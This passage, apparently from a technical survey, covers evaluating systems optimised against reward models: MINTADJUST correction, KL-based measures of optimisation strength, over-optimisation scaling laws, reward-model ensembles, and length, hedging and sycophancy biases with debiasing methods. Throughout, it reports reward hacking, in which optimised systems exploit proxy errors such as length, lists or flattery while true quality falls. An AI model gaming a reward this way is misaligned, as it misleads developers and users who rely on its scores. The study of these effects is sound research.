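When a task has right answers, evaluators can avoid learned scorers. Kanai and colleagues also tested AISP on HumanEval, which checks each program by running it. With a Llama model guided by UltraRM, AISP solved 41.4% of the problems and best-of-1,024 solved 34.1%. This is stronger evidence for AISP than its average reward, though only for programming.

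### Correcting the guiding score with MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MINTADJUST, that needs no human labels. It replaces the guiding metric's score for each output with an estimate of what that score would normally be, given the scores from other metrics. The steps are:

1. Collect outputs that the guiding metric did not influence, for example greedy translations from the same model.
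2. Score them with the guiding metric and with several others.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the guiding metric's score from the other scores.
4. Score the outputs of every system in the comparison with the other metrics, and use the regression's predictions in place of the guiding scores.

Suppose COMET gives a score of 90 to a translation it selected, but the other metrics give that translation scores that usually go with a COMET score of 87. The adjusted score is then 87. In the main experiment, the regression was a random forest (an average of 1,000 small decision trees), and the other metrics were chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.

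The test covered the 11 language pairs of WMT24 and used every pair of systems that included the COMET-guided one. The measure was soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how strongly human scores and metric scores support one system over another. For each pair of systems, it is 1 minus the absolute difference between the p-value from the human scores and the p-value from the metric scores. P-values of 0.05 and 0.02 give 0.97, while 0.95 and 0.02 give 0.07. The final figure is the average over all pairs.

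| Metric | All pairs | Pairs with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET (the guide) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Over all pairs, MINTADJUST and uncorrected COMET scored practically the same, at 0.8278 and 0.8277. Against strong systems such as GPT-4, MINTADJUST did slightly better, with 0.6846 to COMET's 0.6775. The effect also varied by language pair. Accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.60 for English-to-Japanese translation but fell from 0.81 to 0.72 for English-to-Ukrainian.

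No single alternative metric beat COMET at ranking the systems, even though COMET had chosen one system's outputs. Replacing a good but compromised metric with a less accurate one may therefore not improve the ranking. The character-matching metric chrF, the most different from COMET in origin, did worst by far.

Other versions of MINTADJUST did better. Accuracy over all pairs reached 0.866 when the regression used only metrics that compare translations with a human reference and was trained on the outputs of all the other systems. Some of that lead is probably luck, because this was the best of 18 versions on the same test data. A much simpler method reached 0.846 by putting several metrics of the same kind on a common scale for each translation and averaging them. A plain average of several independent scorers is therefore a sensible first choice.

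The method has limits that better fitting won't remove. If the other metrics overrate the same outputs, the prediction will also be too high. MINTADJUST estimates what COMET would normally give, so it keeps COMET's ordinary errors. It also removes any real improvement that COMET detects and the other metrics miss. The procedure isn't specific to translation, so an evaluator could use it to predict the guiding reward model's scores from those of several other reward models. But the tests cover only one COMET-guided system in one competition, so anyone using it for chatbots should first check it against human choices.

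### Why the guiding score is still worth reporting

The guiding reward model's score shows whether the optimiser works. A held-out score alone cannot show this. If it doesn't change, either the optimiser failed to raise its target or it succeeded and the target was a poor one, and these faults need different repairs.

Systems guided by a reward model fail to score well on that same model more often than one might expect. In experiments by Kanai and colleagues, UltraRM both guided ARGS and scored the responses, yet ARGS averaged −11.97 for one language model on SHP prompts, compared with −1.78 for best-of-1,024. They attribute this to using a reward model for complete responses on partial ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that with one way of rescaling the rewards, a guided system scored 2.65, below the unguided system's 2.95. When Pombal and colleagues used BLEU, an older metric based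 on matching words, to choose among 20 English–Chinese translations, the BLEU score fell from 44.46 to 44.34. It rose to 45.49 with 50 candidates, which suggests that 20 were too few.

The score from the reward model that guided the methods is also the right measure for comparing how well they optimise that reward with the same amount of computation. AISP and best-of-1,024 generate the same number of responses and optimise the same reward, so their average scores can be compared directly for this purpose.

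A results table should have separate columns for the guiding reward and the held-out scores, and state which reward model trained, tuned, selected or steered each system. To compare the two gains, an evaluator can divide each one by the standard deviation of that scorer's scores for different unguided responses to the same prompt. If the guiding score rises by 1.8 standard deviations and the held-out score by 0.9, at least half of the gain in the guiding score is specific to the guiding model. The other half may be real improvement in quality, or error that the two scorers share.

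## How the score departs from quality as optimisation increases

As developers optimise a system harder for a reward model, its average reward under that model keeps rising, but the quality of its responses may level off and then fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation. To judge a reported gain, a reader therefore needs to know how much optimisation produced it.

### Measuring the strength of optimisation

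The usual measure is the KL divergence of the optimised system π from the starting system π₀. For one prompt x it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π(· | x)

Researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the optimised system. For each response, they subtract its log-probability under the starting system from its log-probability under the optimised system, then average the differences over responses and prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the earlier example with two responses, moving the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.77 and 0.23 gives a KL divergence of 0.77 × ln(0.77/0.9) + 0.23 × ln(0.23/0.1), or about 0.07 nats. Moving them to 0.31 and 0.69 gives about 1.00 nats.

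Best-of-N has a formula that needs no sampling. Let u be the share of the starting system's responses that score below y. Best-of-N makes y about N × u^(N−1) times as probable as before, because all the other N − 1 draws must score lower. For the winning response, ln u averages −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

| N | KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate against the starting system |
|---|---|---|
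| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

The win rates, as judged by the reward model that does the selecting, come from the limit N/(N + 1), which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They also show that the KL formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a system has only two responses, each equally likely, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however large N is, because best-of-N can at most make the higher-scoring one certain. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the N draws are unlikely to contain duplicates, which is usually true of long answers but not of one-word ones. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion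 models.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment. Tracing how quality changes with optimisation would take a great many human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model to score highly under each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning. As optimisation increased, they recorded the average reward under both the proxy and the gold model, setting the starting system's average to zero.

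The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the average gold reward R well:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α reflects how quickly gold reward improves at first, and β how quickly that improvement diminishes. Both coefficients vary by method and can depend on the proxy's size and training data. The second formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

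Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives the distance, α/(2β), as the maximum score. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

Suppose that α is 0.6 and β is 0.15 for best-of-N. The peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to N of about 148. Suppose also that the proxy reward is 0.8d, since Gao and colleagues found it roughly, though not exactly, linear in d:

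| N | KL | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gold as a share of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 60% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 50% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.71 | 0.60 | 35% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 2.53 | 0.40 | 16% |

For reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the gold reward would peak at 0.82, where d = e (about 2.72) and the KL divergence is 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then found that it held up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger language model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty worked like stopping early, since the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty.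 Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall, because in the earlier best-of-16 example, where errors were independent and normally distributed, more selection always improved quality.

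### How much improvement the preference data allow

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ ln M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence.

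If the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N draws is about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean for large N. The KL divergence of best-of-N is about ln N − 1, so the gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence. But this assumes that someone can recognise the best draw. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so even perfect use of the data can't do better than picking the best of them, a gain of about σ√(2 ln 2M).

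Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses comes close to this limit. It takes about M comparisons and reveals the responses' complete order. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so this method achieves at least about 1/√2 of the limit when M is large. If the labels are noisy, ranking the responses by their share of wins works almost as well, because the noise averages out.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. These formed 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and applied best-of-N to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

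For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, and with only ten points the two are hard to tell apart. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit slightly better than ln M, and the difference was statistically significant. The fit still explained about 95% of the variation when noise reversed a third of the labels.

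Under this formula, extra data bring rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by 40%, and a further tenfold increase would add only 9%. A developer can't use the formula to calculate exactly when to stop, because the full theory multiplies M by the share of compared responses that are relevant to a new prompt, and that share is unknown. The formula also describes only the height of the peak, and the fall beyond it depends on the proxy's particular errors.

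### Comparing systems at different strengths

The same difference between two mean scores deserves less trust the further the systems have moved from where they started. In the best-of-N example above, going from N = 4 to 16 raises the proxy reward by 0.45 and the gold reward by 0.15. Going from 16 to 256 raises the proxy reward by 0.62 but the gold reward by only 0.06. Going from 256 to 60,000 raises the proxy reward by 0.82 and lowers the gold reward by 0.20.

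Two systems that use the same optimisation method and starting model should therefore be compared at the same KL divergence. It is better still to compare their curves of held-out reward or win rate against KL, made by varying N or the KL penalty. For example, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests a method that retrains the reward model during reinforcement learning. Tuning the KL penalty of the standard method improved its best gold score, so a comparison at one untuned setting would have exaggerated the new method's lead. The new method still had the better curve and the higher peak.

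Comparing optimisation methods at equal KL divergence doesn't work. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same over-optimisation. Some changes to a system also raise its KL divergence without affecting the guiding reward or the held-out reward. When the two methods share a guiding reward model, plotting held-out reward against guiding reward is more informative. In Gao and colleagues' version of this plot, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

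Points on a plot of reward against KL divergence can also be misleading. The best-of-N formula may overstate KL divergence and make best-of-N look less efficient than it is. For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a separate system roughly to convergence for each penalty, because a point taken partway through one run may have a lower reward than is achievable at that KL divergence.

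### Gold rewards and human preferences

An average gold reward is also an average under a fixed reward model. It shows how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its training data, and any errors in the gold model's scores are counted as part of quality.

One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The gold model ranked these two answers sensibly. But best-of-30,000 selected a rambling answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. If the proxy and the gold model share such errors, the experiment will understate over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as a reason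 their results might not carry over to real settings. Their set-up also leaves out any mismatch between what annotators choose and what they actually want.

Human judgements provide direct evidence that quality rises and then falls as optimisation increases. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisers to different degrees for an early version of their reward model, and asked people to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

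Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern for a chatbot in *AlpacaFarm*. They trained reward models on crowd workers' choices, then applied PPO, best-of-N and expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-N responses) at increasing strengths. People compared the outputs with those of an older OpenAI model. As the proxy reward increased, the win rate rose at first and then fell.

Dubois and colleagues also tried replacing people with a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators about as often as another person did (65% compared with 66%). When GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the verdicts, no over-optimisation appeared, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. These results differed sharply from those based on human judgments. GPT-4 is much more consistent with itself than people are with one another: a single label differed from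 the majority of three others about 10% of the time for GPT-4 and 35% for people. When the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random, over-optimisation reappeared.

Noisy labels may cause over-optimisation by making the proxy worse, but they can't be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even with perfectly consistent labels. In experiments with such clean labels, though, gold reward may peak later in optimisation than it would with a proxy trained on real people's choices. These experiments are good evidence that over-optimisation happens and are useful for comparing methods, but a developer can't use them to predict the KL divergence at which people will start to like a system less.

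On tasks with right answers, a reward model can be checked without people or a gold model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used each of 14 existing reward models to choose among up to 1,024 solutions to mathematics problems. They plotted the proxy reward and the true accuracy against d, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the accuracy curve. A value of 0 means the curves coincide. In the best-of-N example above, with gold reward in place of accuracy, the value up to N = 256 is about 1.07, so the area between the curves is slightly larger than the area under the gold curve. Reward models with lower values tended to produce better systems, both with best-of-64 and with PPO. The method requires more than 500,000 generated solutions per reward model and does not measure qualities such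 as tone.

### Ensembles and conservative scoring

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several of them should leave less error to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with groups of five models. In some groups, the models shared a pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for the final training on preferences. In others, each model also had its own pretraining run.

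All the reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different ones more than half the time. In best-of-N summarisation, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting system's on 85.3% of prompts when a single model made the selection, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores fell least often when the system was trained against a separately pretrained ensemble.

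Conservative scoring goes further by lowering a response's score when the ensemble members disagree, for example by taking the lowest score or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. The members' scores need a common zero, because otherwise the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest arbitrary constant for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by training the rewards for each pair of responses to sum to roughly zero. Conservative rules still did little better than the plain mean, and only with the smaller reward models.

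How much averaging helps depends on the correlation between the members' errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the mean error for J members with equal error variance σ² and average correlation ρ:

Var = σ² × ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

This equals the variance for J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) has a matching formula for accuracy. For members that are each right 84.1% of the time, the two formulas give:

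| Ensemble | Equivalent independent members | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 84.1% |
| Four members, ρ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 89.7% |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 92.1% |
| Four members, ρ = 0 | 4 | 97.7% |

Real ensembles seem closer to the second row than the fourth. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their architectures and developers differed.

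Agreement among the members can't rule out a shared error. If every member overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the response were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't separate the two cases, so outside evidence of quality is necessary. They also show that, if the errors' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement of the best of N responses is at most √(2v ln N), apart from any constant offset for the prompt, where v is the variance of the mean error. With ρ = 0.5, four members lower this bound by 21% and an unlimited number by 29%, but it keeps rising as N grows.

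The main test compared rules for combining the scores of five reward models. For each of 120 mathematics problems, each rule was used to rank 32 solutions, and the highest-ranked one was selected. Ranking by the mean of the five scores gave a correct solution for 12 problems, ranking by the lowest of the five gave one for 13, and the best single model gave one for 9. These differences are too small to rank the rules. The ensemble's benefit was clearer when compared with the average result of the five single models. Its scores overstated the quality of the selected solutions less, and those solutions were modestly more accurate.

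With enough optimisation, a system can exploit the errors that an ensemble's members share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the combined judgment of several language models as the training reward for mathematics. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. If an ensemble guided a system, its average score for that system needs the same caution as a score from a single model that did so.

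Eisenstein and colleagues identified some of the shared errors by examining the outputs. About 8% of the responses in their helpfulness data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half did. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble was trained on people's choices between summaries, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it was trained to check facts. A scorer trained on the same preferences can miss such changes. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced theirs with a general language model not trained on the preference data, they found more cases where further optimisation had made the responses worse.

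## Testing and correcting for length, format and tone

Surface features are properties of a response that can change while the content stays the same. Examples are length, lists, jargon, flattery and expressed confidence. Reward models often overrate length and lists.

The bias starts in the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the data behind the first Skywork reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. *ODIN* (2024) attributes much of the wordiness that RLHF produces to raters' preference for longer responses.

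Bradley-Terry training converts these patterns into reward. If a network could detect only lists, it would minimise its loss by scoring a response with a list ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, above one without. A real network detects much more, but lists are easier to detect than factual errors. If good answers often came with lists, the network assigns to the list some of the reward that should go to the content.

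Suppose a scorer adds s points for each unit of a feature, and that systems A and B have average feature values f_A and f_B. Then

measured gap = gap without the feature's effect + s × (f_A − f_B)

If both systems average 300 words, the scorer's bias on length cancels. A badly biased scorer can therefore compare one pair of systems fairly and rank another pair in the wrong order. An evaluator needs both s and the systems' average feature values to tell which case applies.

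### Rewriting responses to isolate one feature

The main way to estimate s is to rewrite a response so that one feature changes but the content does not, then measure the change in score. Just comparing the scores of long and short responses doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long responses may also be more complete or better written.

A language model can do the rewriting, but it usually changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice:

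1. Take a sample of responses.
2. Ask a language model to change one feature and nothing else, for example to express the same content in more words.
3. Ask it to reverse that change in the rewritten text.
4. Score both rewrites and average the differences. Ignore the original's score.

In one example, a film review full of typos starts with a vowel. GPT-4o rewrites it to start with a consonant and also corrects the typos without being asked. The original scores −7.6. The first rewrite scores −5.6, and so does a second rewrite that starts with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither has typos.

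The method gives an unbiased estimate if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the reward separately from the feature under test. Length can break the first condition, because a model that lengthens an answer may add new facts or mistakes, and one that shortens it may drop a step. The evaluator should read some of the rewrites and, where there is a right answer, check that the rewrite keeps it. Reber and colleagues spent only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

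Reber and colleagues also applied their rewrite method to several leading reward models and found much larger effects of length in raw comparisons than with rewrites. They suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of raw comparisons. Lengthening short answers may also raise their scores by more than shortening long answers lowers them, so an evaluator should measure both effects.

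### Length and hedging in five reward models

A rewrite test can show whether style affects a reward model's score more than correctness does on questions with right answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *One Bias After Another*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, they collected three solutions from a small Llama model: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

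| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins (%) | Wordy correct solution wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 0.6B) | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 8B) | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Allen AI (Llama, 8B) | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they are similar in length. It appears to do well on the wordy solutions only because it rewards length. The four newer models penalize length, and the Allen AI model's accuracy drops by 25 points when the correct solution becomes wordy. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard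 reward models gave lower scores to longer mathematical answers, though it compared naturally occurring answers rather than rewrites.

These newer models may not penalise length on every kind of prompt. On the mixed prompts of RewardBench 2, their scores tended to rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Either the longer responses there were better, or the bias differs between mathematics and other subjects. An evaluator therefore has to test for length bias on the kind of prompt they plan to use.

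Fein and colleagues tested tone by comparing "The answer is…" with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think…", using questions from four datasets on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When they hedged only the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the others. On mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model, the leading scalar model on RewardBench 2, scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged correct one 73.5% of the time.

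Hedging a wrong answer usually lowered its score too, although hedged wrong answers mislead people less. On the same mathematics questions, this Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version only 0.7% of the time. There were exceptions. On one general-knowledge dataset, for example, the Allen AI model scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. In general, a system that hedges will have a lower average reward under these scorers than an equally accurate one that never does.

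Testing for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, requires changing the prompt. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best of the five reward models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time.

### Comparing the scorer with people

People may also like a feature that raises the score, so a higher score alone doesn't show bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore showed the same rewrites to people, four Skywork reward models and three LLM judges. For each of five features, they used the double-rewrite method to make 100 pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

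The reward models chose the response with more structure in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier response in 60.1%. But people liked structure about as often, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than guessing. With 100 pairs per feature, each rate has a standard error of up to 5 points. The vagueness questions were also all about research on language technology, where a vague answer is a clear fault.

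Averaged across the five features, the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The training data leaned only slightly towards jargon, so the models seem to have amplified a weak pattern.

The LLM judges chose the more flattering response in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, while the scalar reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. If a reward model and an LLM judge disagree about two systems, one possible reason is that one system flatters the user more.

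### Adjusting a comparison for length

Suppose system A's responses average 400 words, system B's average 250, and A's average reward is 0.90 higher. The evaluator lengthens and shortens responses from both systems and finds that 100 extra words with no new content add 0.4 to the score. A's extra 150 words then account for 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 of its lead, leaving 0.30.

The adjusted gap is less certain than the original one because the slope is also an estimate. If the slope has a standard error of 0.1 per 100 words, the correction has a standard error of 0.15. If the original gap has a standard error of 0.07 and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the adjusted gap is √(0.07² + 0.15²), or about 0.17. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.62, so A's lead is no longer clearly different from zero. More rewrites would narrow the interval.

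A single slope also assumes that each extra word has the same effect at every length. A safer method is to shorten A's responses to about 250 words, lengthen B's to about 400, and score the rewrites. If shortening lowers A's average reward by 0.70 and lengthening raises B's by 0.50, A's adjusted lead is between 0.20 and 0.40.

#### Why the slope should come from rewrites

Regressing raw scores on length is easier, but it attributes to length the effects of anything correlated with it. Suppose that, in ordinary responses, each additional 100 words goes with 0.7 more reward, of which 0.4 is due to length and 0.3 to better content. Correcting with the raw slope would subtract 1.05 from A's lead and put A behind by 0.15, because the correction would also penalise A for better content.

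*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows how far such a correction can overshoot. One method it tests uses locally weighted regression to estimate the typical reward at each length from ordinary responses, then subtracts that estimate. Another subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. The paper tests them on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard pairs and the right answer has it in the easy pairs, so a scorer that ignored style would be equally accurate on both.

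| Reward model | Correction | Easy pairs (%) | Hard pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7 | 45.7 |
| GRM (2B) | Local regression | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX | Local regression | 59.6 | 80.1 |

Local regression worked well for GRM, whose accuracy became almost equal on the two kinds of pair. For FsfairX, it replaced a strong bias towards elaborate answers with a fairly strong bias against them, and overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Reporting accuracy on the hard pairs alone would have shown a gain of 30 points.

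Regression can also fail because it pools different prompts. Some prompts call for long answers, and a reward model may give all the answers to those prompts high scores, so the pooled slope partly reflects differences between prompts. Lamparth and colleagues applied local regression to five reward models on the AlpacaEval prompts. Over the pooled responses, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models penalised length after the correction, three of them more strongly than they had originally favoured or penalised it. A paired comparison of two systems depends on differences within prompts, so the correlation to check is the one among responses to the same prompt.

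#### When length is real quality

The rewrites add words without adding content, so if A's extra words contain a useful example or a warning, the reward for them remains in the adjusted difference of 0.30. This is another reason to prefer rewrites to regression.

However, the line between wording and content isn't always clear. Spelling out each step of a calculation may add no information for an expert but a great deal for a beginner. If people also prefer the longer rewrites, part of the 0.4 is a legitimate preference. For example, if people choose the version with 100 extra words 55% of the time, and the scorer's unit is one point of log-odds, that preference is worth ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Only the other 0.20 per 100 words is then bias, so the correction falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and A keeps a lead of 0.60. If people instead find the longer versions tedious, the correction should be larger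 than 0.60.

Length can also be part of the task. A system that writes 400 words when the user asked for 100 has failed to follow the instruction, and an evaluator who adjusts for length should still count it as an error.

*ODIN* compares methods at the same response length, which needs no slope. It trains each system under many settings and plots an LLM judge's verdicts against mean response length. An evaluator who controls the systems can do this too. Telling a finished system to write 250 words is easier, but it tests how the system behaves under that instruction, not how it normally answers.

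### Removing a direction from the scorer

Evaluators can also correct the scorer itself, for example by retraining it. *ODIN* trains a reward model with two output heads, pushes one to correlate with length and the other not to, and then discards the length head. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on pairs in which the rejected response had an added bias, such as jargon. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models' preference for structure had been close to people's and the training weakened it.

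Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining. Their method finds the direction in which the vector that enters the output head moves when a response becomes wordier, and removes it:

1. Run the reward model on wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers, and save the vectors that enter the head.
2. Subtract the mean vector of the concise versions from that of the wordy ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p.
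3. For each new response with vector h, compute h′ = h − (p · h)p, which has no component along p.
4. Let the head compute the reward from h′.

In a two-dimensional example, let p be (1, 0) and let the head's weights w be (0.5, 1). A wordy response has the vector (3, 4) and a concise one (1, 4), so their rewards are 5.5 and 4.5. Removing the first component turns both vectors into (0, 4), so both rewards become 4.0.

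On the GSM8K test, removing the length direction raised the Allen AI model's accuracy on wordy correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. The larger Qwen-based Skywork model rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is also a success because it showed that the model can't recognise correct solutions. Removing a hedging direction in the same way almost eliminated the penalty for hedging, which then ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction.

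The correction can change the scale of the rewards, though. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2. The evaluator therefore has to rescore every system with the corrected scorer.

The method didn't work for sycophancy. On mathematics questions, the Allen AI model accepted wrong suggestions from the user 75.6% of the time before the correction and 88.7% of the time after it, and correct suggestions helped it much less often. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user overlaps too much with useful signals for a single direction to separate them. They put sensitivity to particular models' writing styles in the same category.

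Shinoda and colleagues edit the network at an earlier stage. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most with length, exclamation marks, bold text, paragraph breaks or words repeated from the prompt, and fix each at its median value, which affects less than 2% of the neurons. The method avoided the large losses that local regression caused on RM-Bench's easy pairs, but it also corrected much less. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell slightly for FsfairX.

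### Choosing the correction for each dataset

The methods of Fein and of Shinoda require someone to decide in advance which biases to correct. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) automates that choice. Its method, BiasReducer, edits only the weights of the output head. This is similar to Fein and colleagues' method because, with a linear head, removing p from every response's vector gives the same rewards as removing p from the head's weights once. In the two-dimensional example, the weights would change from (0.5, 1) to (0, 1).

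In the first of BiasReducer's three stages, a small network learns to describe the difference between a preferred and a rejected response using a few numbers at a time. Training ties particular numbers to named features, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. For length, one number has to track natural differences in word count and move in the right direction when a rewrite makes a response longer or shorter.

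The second stage prepares an edit for each feature. If C is the direction in which the reward model's vectors vary with the feature, the edited weights are

w′ = w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C

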